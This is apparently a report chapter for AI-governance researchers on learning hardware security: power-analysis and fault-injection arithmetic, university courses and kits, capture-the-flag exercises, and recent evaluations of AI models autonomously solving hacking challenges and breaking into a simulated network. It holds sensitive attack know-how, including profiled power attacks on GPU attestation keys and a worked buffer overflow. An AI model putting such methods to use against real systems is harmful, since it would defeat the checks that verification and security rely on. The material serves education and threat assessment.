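The 28 is easy to derive when *r* is small. A correlation estimated from *n* traces is typically off by about 1/√*n*, so the gap between the estimates for a right and a wrong guess is typically off by about √(2/*n*). If the errors follow a bell curve and the attacker wants a given wrong guess to overtake the right one only once in 10,000 attempts, *r* has to be 3.72 times the gap's typical error. Solving *r* = 3.72 · √(2/*n*) gives *n* = 2 · 3.72² / *r*², or about 28/*r*².

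| Correlation *r* | Traces needed | Time at 1,000 traces a second | Time at one trace a second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 112 | 0.1 seconds | 2 minutes |
| 0.1 | 2,800 | 3 seconds | 47 minutes |
| 0.01 | 280,000 | 5 minutes | 3 days |
| 0.001 | 28 million | 8 hours | 11 months |

The first row looks realistic for an unprotected device. In the *Power Analysis Based Side Channel Attack* (2018) experiment, 20 traces were too few to identify the key, but about 100 made it obvious.

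A defence that cuts the correlation tenfold makes the attacker collect a hundred times as many traces, but the attack still works. Whether that is enough protection depends on the rest of the system. If the attacker owns the chip and can make it encrypt 1,000 times a second, going from *r* = 0.01 to *r* = 0.001 adds a working day of trace collection, which an owner under a ten-year treaty has ample time to do.

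As the last column of the table suggests, another defence is to limit how often the chip uses the key. A chip that used it once a minute would take 53 years to produce 28 million traces. In a later lecture, Nagpal (2024) describes a stricter version in which the device replaces its key after every two encryptions, so an attacker can't collect enough traces from any one key. This is harder to do with the key that signs attestation reports, because each new key needs a certificate.

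The formula gives another reason to object to many chips sharing one key. An owner could measure 100 of them at once and pool the traces, which would cut the time needed from 11 months to about three days. If each chip has its own key, traces from one chip don't help recover the key of another.

### How students test a defence

*Comprehensive Open-Source SCA Course Modules for Hands-On IoT Security Education* (Fernandes Augusto, Olney and colleagues) describes three exercises from the University of South Florida. In one, students recover an AES key from a small training board, then add a random delay to the encryption program and repeat the attack. In the sample results, the attack finds all 16 bytes of the key before the change and none afterwards.

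Random delays make power analysis harder but don't necessarily prevent it. Suppose the delay moves the lookup among ten equally likely moments. At any one moment, only a tenth of the traces contain the signal, so *r* falls about tenfold and the original attack needs about 100 times as many traces. An attacker who adds up the power over all ten moments needs only about ten times as many, and one who realigns the traces by matching their shapes may need hardly any more than before. NewAE, the company that makes the training board, teaches this realignment in a free advanced course. A reviewer who reads that an attack failed should therefore ask how many traces the testers collected and whether they adapted the attack to the defence.

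The password exercise in the same set is better on this point. Students attack a password checker that waits for a random time before it reports an error. Fernandes Augusto and colleagues explain that the attack still works because the power spike it relies on comes before the delay starts. Students can see on their own plots that the defence is in the wrong place.

Masking is a stronger defence. The chip splits each secret value *v* into a random number *m* and the combination *v* ⊕ *m*, where ⊕ flips the bits of *v* wherever *m* has a 1. Either part alone is random, so the power the chip draws while handling it doesn't depend on *v*. The attacker has to combine measurements from two moments, and the noise in both makes this much harder. Splitting the value into more parts makes the attack harder still. A claim that a chip has "masked" cryptography should therefore include the number of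 parts, much as a claim of tamper resistance should include the certification level.

Designers can estimate the strength of a defence before they sell the chip. *Hardware Countermeasures against DPA* (Mangard, 2004) develops a method for calculating how combinations of defences change the number of measurements an attack needs. *Leverage the Average* (2022) describes how to run the analysis on simulated power traces before manufacture. A governance researcher can't do either of these, but can ask a manufacturer for the estimated number of measurements.

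### Fault injection in principle

A chip works reliably only within certain limits of voltage and clock speed. In fault injection, an attacker pushes it outside those limits for an instant, which may make it skip an instruction or store a wrong value and then carry on as normal. If the skipped instruction is the one that rejects software with an invalid signature, the chip starts that software anyway.

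Attackers seldom hit the right instant on the first try, so the difficulty of an attack depends on how many tries they get. If one try in 10,000 works and the chip restarts every second, the attack takes just under three hours on average. If the designer added a second, equally strong check that failed independently of the first, one try in 100 million would work and the average would rise to about three years. But the same disturbance may upset both checks, which would make the increase smaller.

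For a verification claim, it matters whether the attacker gets a key or only skips one instruction. A stolen key lets the owner forge reports from any computer. A skipped instruction affects one chip, possibly only until it restarts, so an owner who wanted to misuse 10,000 chips might have to attack each one separately. Faults can sometimes reveal keys too, because an attacker may be able to work out the key by comparing a correct output with a faulty one. They can also undermine other defences. For example, a fault could skip the instruction that enforces the once-a-minute limit on the key.

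### MIT's Secure Hardware Design

The best-known course with labs open to outsiders is Mengjia Yan's at MIT. Yan released the first five labs in 2022 and described them in Computer Architecture Today, a blog for researchers. Sixteen MIT students had tried them that spring, and almost all finished every lab with some help from a teaching assistant.

By 2026 the course had grown. According to MIT's *Secure Hardware Design (Spring 2026)*, students must complete all eight labs to pass, and in them they carry out their own attacks on real machines. The course is mainly for final-year undergraduates and graduate students who have a good grasp of computer architecture and have programmed in C, a background few policy researchers have.

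MIT's *Secure Hardware Design*, the public website, lists six of the labs.

| Lab | What the learner does | Difficulty | Equipment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Website fingerprinting | Works out which website someone is visiting from timing data | Easy | A web browser |
| ASLR bypasses | Finds where a program sits in memory, although the system has placed it at random | Easy | Linux server |
| Spectre | Reads protected memory through instructions that the processor runs in advance and then discards | Medium | Linux server |
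| CPU fuzzing | Writes a program that searches a processor design for bugs and backdoors | Medium | Linux server |
| Cache side channels | Sends and steals data by timing access to the processor's fast memory | Hard | Linux server, with tuning |
| Rowhammer | Flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing the rows next to them | Hard | Linux server, with tuning |

All the servers need an x86 processor, the type Intel and AMD make. In most of the six labs, the attacker is a program on the same machine as its victim, as in cloud computing. None of the labs involves measuring power or disturbing a voltage, and even Rowhammer, a fault attack, works through software.

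Website fingerprinting is the lab to start with, because it needs only a browser and teaches students to check why an attack works. Students first write what appears to be an attack on the cache, the processor's fast memory, and train a model to recognise websites from the timings. They then change the attack slightly and try to explain why it works. As Yan describes in Computer Architecture Today, they find that most of the signal comes from interrupts, when the system pauses to deal with something else. Protecting only the cache would therefore leave most of the attack intact.

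A verifier who tries to recognise AI training from a data centre's power use is doing something very similar. The classifier may score well in tests for a reason nobody has identified. If that reason is a pattern the operator can easily change, the classifier won't stay accurate when the operator wants to cheat. Someone who has done the lab should be quicker to ask what the classifier is responding to.

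The processor-fuzzing lab is also relevant to treaties, because a state that doesn't trust a chip's supplier has to look for backdoors. The lab is much easier than the real task, though, because students have the design, while a state usually has only the finished chip.

An outsider can use the lecture materials and do the labs alone. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Secure Hardware Design* (2025) also includes the previous year's version of the course, with its assignments. Yan said in 2022 that the team wouldn't release solutions, because MIT reuses the labs, but invited individuals to write if they wanted to try them. The lack of solutions matters less because most of the original labs were capture-the-flag challenges, so learners know they have succeeded when they obtain the secret. Having no teaching assistant to ask when stuck is probably the bigger obstacle.

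MIT allows students to use AI tools for the labs, but warns that overuse may get in the way of learning. It recommends using them to discuss concepts, not to get solutions. It also says that AI agents may be unable to help with many exercises, because these depend on specific hardware details. That limitation may not last long, since the coding agents behind the record factorisations of September 2026 also had to get software running well on real machines.

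The 2026 course was the first with an in-class exam. The exam may be partly a response to AI, though MIT gives no reason for it. It counts for only 10% of the grade, against 80% or 90% for the labs, so a poor result would be unlikely to ruin the grade of a student who had an AI model do most of the work. Someone studying alone has no grade at stake, and can make a rule of writing down after each lab, without help, why the attack worked and what would have stopped it.

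### Measuring what students learn

The South Florida exercises are part of a larger course that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded. In *Improving Student Learning in Hardware Security*, Karam, Katkoori and Mozaffari-Kermani describe nine experiments on two cheap boards that students can take home. One board, the ChipWhisperer Nano, has a chip to attack and a circuit that records the chip's power use. The other has a chip whose circuits students can rearrange. The experiments include power analysis of AES, timing attacks, random-number generators and malicious circuits hidden in a processor.

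Karam and colleagues wanted to know whether games would improve the course. They planned to alternate ordinary semesters with semesters that had game elements, and to compare grades and surveys from before and after each one. In the surveys, students rate their own skills from 1 to 5.

The results so far are limited. *Engaged Student Learning with Gamified Labs* (Karam, Katkoori and Mozaffari-Kermani) reports that the 42 students in the first semester without game elements, in autumn 2022, became significantly more confident about the course topics. Results from the first semester with game elements were not yet available. Only about 10% of the 2022 students knew anything about side-channel analysis beforehand, so their confidence was likely to rise. Confidence is also a poor measure of judgment, because a student who wrongly believes that random delays stop power analysis may feel very confident.

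The design also can't show whether labs teach more than lectures. Both versions of the course include the labs, so the comparison tests only the games.

The choice of games also affects what students learn. In the original plan, each team would defend its program and then attack another team's. A leaderboard would rank a team that extracted the key with 3,000 traces above one that needed 5,000, which would have taught students to measure security by the effort an attack takes. The teachers chose badges for technical skills instead, and a student can earn a gold one by fitting a curve to a histogram. The badges reward useful laboratory habits, but the leaderboard would have been better practice for someone who has to judge a verification claim.

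A course at Ruhr University Bochum teaches hardware reverse engineering, which means working out a chip's design from the finished product. A state would need this skill to check that a foreign chip contains nothing hidden. In *Designing a Hardware Reverse Engineering Course*, Karadağ, Paar and colleagues (2026) reviewed nine runs of the course. In the first two, many students lacked the background for the practical tasks, so the teachers added a separate theory course before the practical one. The theory course carried five credits and the practical one three. Some students took only the theory course, so the teachers merged the two.

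Karadağ and colleagues also tried replacing the exam with a long final project. The project tested practical skill better, but it took teachers too much time and made cheating hard to prevent. In the latest run they went back to a written exam and kept six smaller projects, which count for up to 45% of the grade. The exam includes tasks that require applying skills in an unfamiliar setting. These lessons come mainly from course records and a discussion among six teachers, so they are better evidence about how to run a course than about how much students learned. The lessons still suggest that a beginner should expect to spend time on digital circuits before the interesting part, and that it's tempting to stop after the theory.

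### Other courses, books and kits

The University of New South Wales (UNSW) *Syllabus* (2026) describes the broadest of the university courses. The course's five labs cover power analysis, fault injection, reverse engineering, a side channel through a chip's built-in test circuits, and circuits that identify a chip by its tiny manufacturing differences. Students also analyse a real security incident, and must pass a practical hardware challenge to pass the course. One aim is to teach students to find weaknesses in unfamiliar systems, which is very close to what a reviewer of verification claims does.

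Graz University of Technology's *Side-Channel Security (SS 2026)* spends more time on attacks carried out through software. The first half covers caches, Rowhammer and trusted execution environments, among other topics, and Nagpal teaches the last six sessions. Students work in pairs on two exercises, and their grade depends on an interview about what they submitted. An interview is a good way to find out whether students understand an attack or have only managed to make a program run. A self-taught learner could ask a friend with a technical background to interview them about their work.

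Outsiders can take a shorter version online. *Physical and Advanced Side-Channel Attacks* (Gruß, 2025) has five units of about two hours each. The first three cover power analysis and masking through a story about flatmates who try to copy a student card. The course has no formal prerequisites, but Gruß expects some background, such as an earlier course in the series. The certificate only confirms that the learner answered at least 75% of the self-assessment questions correctly.

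*The Hardware Hacking Handbook*, by Jasper van Woudenberg and Colin O'Flynn, goes from taking a device apart to power analysis and fault injection. O'Flynn also created the ChipWhisperer kits, so they go well with the book. NewAE's *The ChipWhisperer Series* lists the Nano at $60, the Lite at $360 and the Husky at $630. The most expensive package in NewAE's *Starter Kits*, with extra probes and target chips, costs $1,400. The Nano is enough for most beginners, though it can disturb a chip's voltage but not its clock. According to NewAE's *Overview and Comparison*, it has many limitations, especially when the target is another company's device.

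Students can learn the analysis without buying a kit. NewAE provides recorded traces with its free tutorials, and the openly licensed *Hardware Security Simulated Labs* combine recorded traces with a program that simulates faults. But with recordings, as Karam and colleagues point out, a student can't add a defence to the chip and measure again. That second measurement is probably the most valuable part of the exercise for a governance researcher, so a $60 Nano is worth buying for anyone who reaches that stage.

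| Material | Main topics | Equipment | Cost to an outsider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIT's labs | Attacks on processors through software | Browser, or x86 Linux server | Free apart from the server |
| UNSW | Power analysis, faults, reverse engineering | Real or emulated hardware | Public syllabus, labs for enrolled students |
| Graz, on campus | Caches, Rowhammer, trusted execution environments, power analysis | Mostly a computer | Some handouts online, exercises for enrolled students |
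| Gruß's online course | Power analysis, masking, processor side channels | A computer | Free |
| *The Hardware Hacking Handbook* | Timing, power analysis, faults, taking devices apart | Optional for reading | The price of the book, with a free sample chapter |
| ChipWhisperer tutorials | Power analysis and faults | None with recorded traces, otherwise a kit | Free, or $60 to $1,400 |
| *Hardware Security Simulated Labs* | Power analysis and faults | None | Free |

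A beginner who can write simple Python could do the first ChipWhisperer tutorial with recorded traces, then buy a Nano and repeat the random-delay exercise. Python matters more than electronics at this stage. When Fernandes Augusto and colleagues piloted their exercises in 2021, many students struggled to turn the ideas into working code.

### From a training board to a data-centre GPU

The Nano's target is a small microcontroller that runs one simple program on a board designed to be easy to attack. The kit measures in step with the target's clock, so attacks can succeed at a much lower sampling rate than an ordinary oscilloscope would need. An AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, many of which switch at once, and sits under a heavy cooling system. An attacker would first have to find out where the chip stores its key and when it uses the key.

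Nagpal's rule that doubling the variance of the noise doubles the number of traces needed still applies. Suppose the rest of the GPU makes the power fluctuate 100 times as much as noise does on a training board. The variance is then 10,000 times as large, so an attack that took 100 traces takes roughly a million. At 1,000 traces a second, collecting them takes about 17 minutes.

The owner of a GPU may be able to avoid the noise that makes power analysis difficult, either by leaving the rest of the GPU idle while it signs a report or by holding a small magnetic probe over the part of the chip that does the signing. Noise is therefore a weak argument that a GPU resists power analysis when the person suspected of cheating controls the noise. A stronger argument would rest on masking, a limit on the number of signatures, or packaging that is hard to open without leaving traces.

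Most beginners' exercises attack AES keys, but attestation relies on signatures, so the South Florida exercise on RSA is more relevant to attestation. A simple RSA program does one multiplication for each 0 in the key and two for each 1, so students can read the bits from the spacing of the patterns in the power trace. In the sample result, they recover 31 of 32 bits. The 28/*r*² formula doesn't apply to this attack, because the order of the operations reveals the key and a few traces may be enough. A well-designed chip prevents this particular leak by doing the same operations whatever the key is.

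Attackers can also practise on AI chips before attacking the real target. In a profiled attack, the attacker first studies an identical device with a known key, records what each value looks like in the power trace, and then uses these records on the target. Nagpal describes this as more powerful than ordinary power analysis and says the main requirement is access to a similar device. A state with 10,000 identical GPUs can sacrifice a few dozen of them, although it would still need one whose key it knew or could set. Most of the cost is in developing the method, so the first key might cost millions of dollars and the next one very little. A proposal that gives a single cost per chip should specify whether it means the cost of the first key or of later ones.

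Breaking a Nano in an afternoon shows only that an unprotected microcontroller leaks. The number of traces it took is not a sound estimate for an NVIDIA GPU, and published attacks on commercial trusted execution environments are much better evidence about those environments. But the exercise prepares a researcher to read a test report. If a laboratory found no leak after a million traces, the formula implies that any correlation this attack could exploit was below about √(28/1,000,000), or 0.005. An owner who can collect 100 million traces, which takes 28 hours at 1,000 a second, could exploit a correlation one-tenth as strong.

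## What do capture-the-flag exercises teach, now that AI can solve many of them?

Teachers like capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, which include most of MIT's first hardware labs, because a computer can mark them. Many are free online, which makes them the easiest way for a self-taught researcher to practise breaking things. But AI models can now solve most beginner challenges, so a list of captured flags is much weaker evidence of a person's skill than it used to be.

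### Formats

A jeopardy CTF, named after the American quiz show, is a set of separate puzzles sorted by subject, typically including cryptography, websites and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). picoCTF, which Carnegie Mellon University runs mainly for beginners, has more than 270 practice puzzles that players can solve in a browser.

In an attack-and-defence contest, every team runs the same flawed programs on its own machine. Teams score by breaking into each other's machines, and must repair their own programs before another team exploits them. Wargames have no time limit or opponents, and each level usually builds on the one before.

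*CTF for education* (Lyu, Dotson and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker needs only one route that works, while a defender has to close all of them. In a verification scheme, the designer is the defender and a cheating prover is the attacker. Jeopardy puzzles give practice only in attack. They also leave out the surrounding system, so players rarely have to decide which part of it is worth attacking.

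In theory, the best format for a governance researcher is probably Build It, Break It, Fix It. As Votipka, Zhang and Mazurek describe in *HackEd*, teams in this contest write a program to a specification, attack each other's programs and then repair the flaws that others found. A team whose program is broken into sees where its reasoning failed. But contests like this need live opponents, so they run only at certain times.

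### One simple challenge

Microcorruption is a free wargame in which the player opens a series of electronic locks. The browser shows the machine instructions and memory contents of each lock's program, which the player can pause at any point. In the first levels that Votipka and colleagues describe, the player finds a password written into the program, then pieces one together from the instructions. The player then causes a buffer overflow by typing more than the program has room for.

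In a simplified example of an overflow, the lock reserves 16 bytes of memory for the password, at positions 0 to 15. Position 16 initially contains a 0, and the program changes it to 1 if the password is right. The lock then opens if position 16 contains a 1.

1. The player types a wrong password, and the lock stays shut.
2. The player reads the instructions and notices that the program accepts up to 48 bytes of input, three times as many as it has room for.
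3. The player types 16 letters, followed by a byte with the value 1.
4. The letters fill the reserved space, and the extra byte lands on position 16.
5. The program checks the password and finds it wrong, so it leaves position 16 alone. Position 16 already contains a 1, and the lock opens.

The programmer assumed that nothing else could write to position 16. The assumption doesn't appear anywhere in the program, so a reader who only checks whether each instruction works correctly will miss it.

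The lock would still pass attestation, because the player never changed its program. Someone who has done this exercise once is less likely to assume that a chip running approved software does what the software's developers intended.

Repairing the lock is a good second exercise. One fix is to accept only 16 bytes. Another is to reset position 16 to 0 just before the check, but the player can still overwrite whatever is stored from position 17 on.

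### Contests with real hardware

The lock in Microcorruption is a simulation. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, holds a yearly contest for student teams that uses real circuit boards. Over most of a semester, each team designs a secure device to MITRE's specification, then tries to break the other teams' devices. Attackers have the physical boards, so they can use power analysis and fault injection.

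In 2025 the device was a satellite TV decoder. Attackers could score by watching a channel after their subscription had expired, or by using another decoder's subscription. Offline licensing of AI chips has the same problem, because the owner holds the chip and wants to use it without a valid licence. The contest is probably the closest practice available for judging such a scheme, but it takes a team, a semester and a good knowledge of C. A policy researcher could still use MITRE's published rules to write a threat model for the decoder.

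Hack@DAC, a contest linked to a chip design conference, gives teams a chip's design code, in which the organisers have hidden flaws. Teams write a report on each flaw they find, covering what it would let an attacker do and what access the attacker would need, and judges score the reports. This is much closer to a reviewer's work than handing in a flag. Like reviewers, teams also don't know how many flaws they have missed.

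Most CTFs cover a narrower range of subjects than a verification scheme requires. Švábenský, Čeleda and colleagues (2021), in *Cybersecurity Knowledge and Skills Taught in Capture the Flag Challenges*, searched 15,963 published solutions for keywords and matched them to a standard university curriculum. Cryptography and network security were common, while human aspects such as social engineering were rare. Keywords are a rough measure, and players may prefer to write about certain subjects. But the gap matters because most tachograph convictions were for procedural fraud, which a player may never have encountered even after solving a hundred puzzles.

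### pwn.college

A beginner can easily get stuck on the first puzzle of an ordinary CTF, because the only feedback is that the answer is wrong. pwn.college, a free website from Arizona State University, breaks each attack into small challenges that each add one idea. *Open Cybersecurity Education* (Nelson, Wasinger and colleagues, 2026) describes the site's first five years of being open to the public. When many learners give up at the same point, the teachers insert an easier challenge before it. Everything runs in a browser, so learners don't have to install tools before they start.

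By November 2025, more than 50,000 people had solved at least one challenge, while only about 5,000 had enrolled in the university's courses over the same period. For more than 13,500 learners, over 90 days passed between their first solved challenge and their latest. Someone who solved one challenge in January and another in May would count, so this doesn't show steady work. Even by this loose measure, nearly three-quarters of the learners had not reached 90 days, although some had only just started.

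Many students in the university's optional course on attacking software, where grades depend entirely on solved challenges, report spending 20 to 30 hours a week, which is 300 to 450 hours over a 15-week semester. A governance researcher doesn't need most of that course. The university's introductory course, which began in 2022, moves more gradually and covers websites, cryptography and attacks on programs.

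Nelson and colleagues also describe a problem they call "digital archaeology". They stream lessons and debugging sessions live, keep the recordings, and leave years of questions and answers in a public chat. A motivated learner can use this archive to compare their misunderstanding with someone else's. But many recordings end with a working attack, and students in the compulsory introductory course were especially likely to skip to that part. The teachers removed or shortened some of the recordings. They also tried making several versions of a challenge, but each challenge teaches one idea, so the versions could differ only superficially and left little to discover for someone who had already seen the idea.

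The best evidence that these skills carry over to other problems comes from an earlier paper, *PWN The Learning Curve* (Nelson and Shoshitaishvili, 2024), which reports that students in a follow-on course found previously unknown flaws in real software. Nobody had planted those flaws, so finding them was much closer to a reviewer's work. It is hard to tell how much the challenges contributed, because the follow-on course also taught students how to look for flaws, and the students who take such a course are probably the keenest. The paper also reports that an overwhelming majority of survey participants said the method deepened their understanding, but people often overestimate how much they have learned.

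### What 31 exercises do to help people learn

Votipka and colleagues did a much broader review of how these exercises teach. In 2019 they identified 45 online exercises meant to be educational. They selected about two-thirds of them, giving priority to the most visited, and added one attack-and-defence contest, for a total of 31. Two researchers worked through 313 challenges, choosing mostly easy ones because they expected organisers to offer beginners the most help.

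The researchers checked each exercise for 30 features of good teaching drawn from general research on learning. The features fell into five groups: building on what learners already know, organising knowledge, practice with feedback, reflection on one's own learning, and a supportive environment. They sent their findings to the organisers of all 31 exercises. Fifteen organisers responded, 13 of them in video interviews.

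No exercise had all 30 features. The table shows some of the most relevant ones.

| Feature | Exercises with it, out of 31 |
| --- | --- |
| Practice in how to use a technique | 30 |
| Some challenges that build on earlier ones | 29 |
| Some way to choose challenges by experience | 23 |
| Clear grouping of challenges by concept | 13 |
| Any programs as complex as real ones | 9 |
| Explanation of when to use a technique elsewhere | 6 |
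| Explanation of why to use it | 5 |
| Practice in writing secure code | 5 |

The low numbers for "when" and "why" are the most worrying for someone who wants to judge verification claims. Votipka and colleagues give the example of three puzzles: a cipher that shifts each letter by the same amount, a password that the player finds by hashing a dictionary, and an RSA key made from primes that are too small. All three attacks work because there are few enough possibilities to try them all. A player who notices this, instead of just learning three separate tricks, can recognize the same weakness when a company commits to its number of chips with a plain hash.

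Nine organisers said they hadn't considered this kind of support. Ten deliberately avoided realistic programs because they wanted players to concentrate on one concept, and real systems involve a lot of tedious work before the interesting part. Eight said it is difficult to check automatically whether a learner has really fixed a flaw.

The review recorded only whether each feature was present, not how well the exercises used it or what anyone learned. Most of the evidence that the features help comes from other subjects, such as programming, and the websites may have changed in the years since the review. Learners can use the numbers to see which features they should expect to supply for themselves, but not to judge which website teaches best.

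Votipka and colleagues suggest that learners predict what an attack will do before running it and, after it works, explain why. Learners can do both without any help from the website. In the lock example, a player who expected the lock to open after 17 letters and found that it didn't would have learned that the last byte's value matters as well as its position.

### Flags and exam marks

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Using Capture the Flag Games in University Courses* (Vykopal, Švábenský and Chang, 2020) compares students' flags with their other marks in an introductory security course in Singapore. Two homework assignments in the course consisted of 23 CTF challenges. Of the 120 students, 37 agreed to take part in the study.

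The rank correlation between students' CTF scores and their other marks was 0.31, compared with 0.89 between the mid-term test and the final exam. One reason is that most students got full marks on the homework, as they had almost a month for each assignment and hints were free. When the researchers included optional bonus challenges, which spread the scores out more, the correlation rose to 0.50. Students who submitted more wrong flags also tended to do worse in the mid-term test, with a correlation of −0.47, so how students reached the flags was about as informative as how many they had.

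Some students probably didn't find their flags themselves. In eight cases, a student submitted the correct flag for one challenge as the answer to another. Two of those flags belonged to challenges the student hadn't unlocked yet. Vykopal and colleagues also mention an earlier study by Chothia and Novakovic, in which flags agreed closely with marks for written answers about the same challenges. Flags can evidently reflect understanding, at least when students do the work themselves.

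### How a verification claim differs from a puzzle

A CTF player knows that the system has a flaw, because somebody put it there. A reviewer of a verification scheme doesn't know this, which changes what an unsuccessful search means. Let *p* be the probability that a scheme has a serious flaw, and *d* the probability that the reviewer would find the flaw if it existed. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that there is a flaw is

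*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

In a CTF, the probability *p* that a flaw exists is 1 before the search and stays at 1 however long the player has searched, so the player should keep looking. For a scheme with *p* = 50%, a reviewer who finds 30% of flaws should still think a flaw 41% likely after finding nothing, while one who finds 90% can lower the estimate to 9%. Reviewers therefore need to know roughly how often they miss flaws, and CTFs can teach them this only for the kinds of flaw that appear in CTFs.

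A CTF also has a clear end, because the flag is either right or wrong, whereas a reviewer has to judge whether an objection matters, which often depends on how much the attack would cost. A player who spends 40 hours on an attack gets the same flag as one who spends an hour. But a treaty might survive an attack that takes a state laboratory six months per chip, and fail because of one that takes an afternoon and works on every chip.

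CTFs hardly ever deal with institutions. Players never have to work out who pays the testing laboratory or whether the inspector is likely to be careless. Physical access is also rare outside hardware contests such as MITRE's, whereas the owner of an AI chip may have physical access to it for years.

Supporters of CTFs could reply that the details matter less than the habit of questioning assumptions. Someone who spends a weekend on one puzzle may have 20 ideas that seem like they should work, and find each time that they had assumed something false. After enough weekends like that, they should be quicker to ask what assumptions a scheme depends on. Nelson and colleagues similarly argue that much of the value lies in discovering the strategy rather than carrying out known steps.

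The reply is plausible, but it depends on the player finding out why each idea failed. Someone who tries things at random until the flag appears may also fail 20 times, but may not learn why. Votipka and colleagues found that few exercises prompt players to reflect on this. None of the studies in this section tested whether CTF players are better than other people at finding flaws in a verification proposal, which is different from testing adversarial thinking in general.

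### How well AI does

AI models used to be much better at answering questions about CTF techniques than at applying them. In *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4, on 3,992 questions based on published solutions. The models did well on multiple-choice questions, but poorly when they had to work out which technique suited a particular situation. Newer models have closed most of this gap for CTFs.

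The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* reported that AI agents beat most of the human teams in two tournaments held by Palisade Research. The best humans stayed ahead for longer. In November 2025, the training company Hack The Box gave the same 36 challenges to human teams and to teams with AI. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human teams, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5% of teams. One human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best team with AI solved 32. In July 2026, an AI entrant came 18th in the finals of Codegate, a contest in Seoul (유, 2026, *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*).

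The newest models can solve almost all the self-contained tasks used to test them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has six tasks that it estimates would take a human expert 8 to 12 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt in spring 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same once AISI removed a limit on how much text it could process. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026) that scores above 80% on well-known CTF benchmarks were common by November.

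AI models can also find attack routes that nobody planted. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with no deliberate way in. The two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because no security team was watching, a set-up error gave the model a head start, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit the public version.

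Real systems are still harder for AI than capture-the-flag exercises. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the hardest category.

These results also matter for verification claims. A threat model may assume that only a well-funded group could find a new way into a monitoring system's software, because experts are scarce. If an AI model can do the work for $50, the threat model needs a new estimate of who could carry out the attack. The results are much weaker evidence about attacks that use a probe or a voltage glitch, because someone still has to handle the chip.

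### Contests built around AI

Organisers have started to design contests with AI in mind. iCTF, a contest for school and university students, added challenges about AI agents in March 2026, according to ACTION's *Scoreboard from the iCTF 2026* (2026). Pogorelec reports that AI agents took part in 17 of the top 25 teams and 33 of the top 100 at Hack The Box's main 2026 contest. This doesn't show that the agents caused the high rankings, since strong teams may be quicker to adopt new tools.

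CSAW, a student-run security event, required entrants to use language models. Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026) analysed the results in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*. The main 2025 contest had 16 challenges. Of the 75 teams that enrolled, 38 took part and 22 submitted at least one valid solution.

| How the team used AI | Teams | Average solved | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People directed a model and ran the tools | 17 | 2.7 | 1–8 |
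| An agent worked without human decisions | 2 | 5.5 | 5–6 |
| A mixture of the two | 3 | 7.7 | 5–9 |

The comparison doesn't establish that a capable agent with occasional human help is the best approach, because two of the groups are tiny and a team that can build an agent probably knew more to begin with. It also describes what people and models achieved together in 2025, so it doesn't show what any of the participants could have done alone or what they learned.

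CSAW also held a five-week contest for beginners, with demonstrations and step-by-step videos. It had 29 participants in 18 teams and five easy challenges that the organisers knew a language model could solve. Most of the beginners preferred simple designs to complicated systems of several agents. In the simple designs, a model had a few tools and tried again after a mistake.

The contest's rules on evidence may be more useful to other teachers than its scores. Xi and colleagues point out that a correct flag doesn't show whether a person or a model did the work. Teams therefore had to submit their conversations with the model or a complete record of the agent's actions. Judges gave no points for a challenge if the record contained the right flag without showing how it was found. Solved challenges made up 30% of the 2025 score, creativity in the use of AI 50%, and the final presentation 20%.

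### A novice with an AI agent

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed one novice for almost a year. She was a computer science student who co-wrote the paper. She had about six years of work experience in operating computer systems but had never done a CTF. Using an AI agent that could run standard hacking tools, she practised on beginners' challenges, then tried five challenges from the previous year's Austrian national contest. The study compared her with 29 people who had tried the contest's challenges and answered a survey.

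They recorded which challenges she solved, how long she took, how many strategies she tried and how much time she spent on each one. She also kept a log and wrote a structured reflection at the end, which her co-author analysed for themes. They concluded that the agent made it easier to start, because it gave her an overview and suggested what to do next. She explored many strategies and spent little time on each. The two authors also raised concerns about trust and dependence on the agent.

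This is a useful, detailed account of one person's experience, but it can't show how novices in general would do. The contestants reported their own times from memory, and some of them had used AI too. More importantly, the comparison measured performance with the agent, and a learner who wants to develop judgment needs to know what they can do without it. Schachner and Wachter cite a study in which people who used AI for tasks with an unfamiliar software library learned less than those who didn't, and the time they saved was not statistically significant.

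Trying many strategies quickly may teach a future reviewer to look at the whole system before settling on one attack, which beginners often fail to do. But if the AI agent both suggests and discards a strategy, the learner may never find out which assumption was wrong.

### What a solved flag still shows

An outsider can't tell from a solved flag whether the person who submitted it, a friend, an old recording or an AI model supplied the answer. Anyone choosing students or fellows by CTF results now needs more evidence, such as a record of the work or an interview like the ones at Graz. A good written explanation is weak evidence by itself, because a model can write that too.

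Flags are still useful to learners, who know how much help they had. A flag gives immediate feedback that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, which is hard to get when discussing a treaty. Skipping the work is more tempting than it was with pwn.college's recordings, because an AI model can produce the solution to a new challenge on request. MIT's advice for its labs, to discuss concepts with AI but not ask for solutions, also suits CTFs. Learners can also check whether they understood an idea by solving, without help, a second challenge that uses it.

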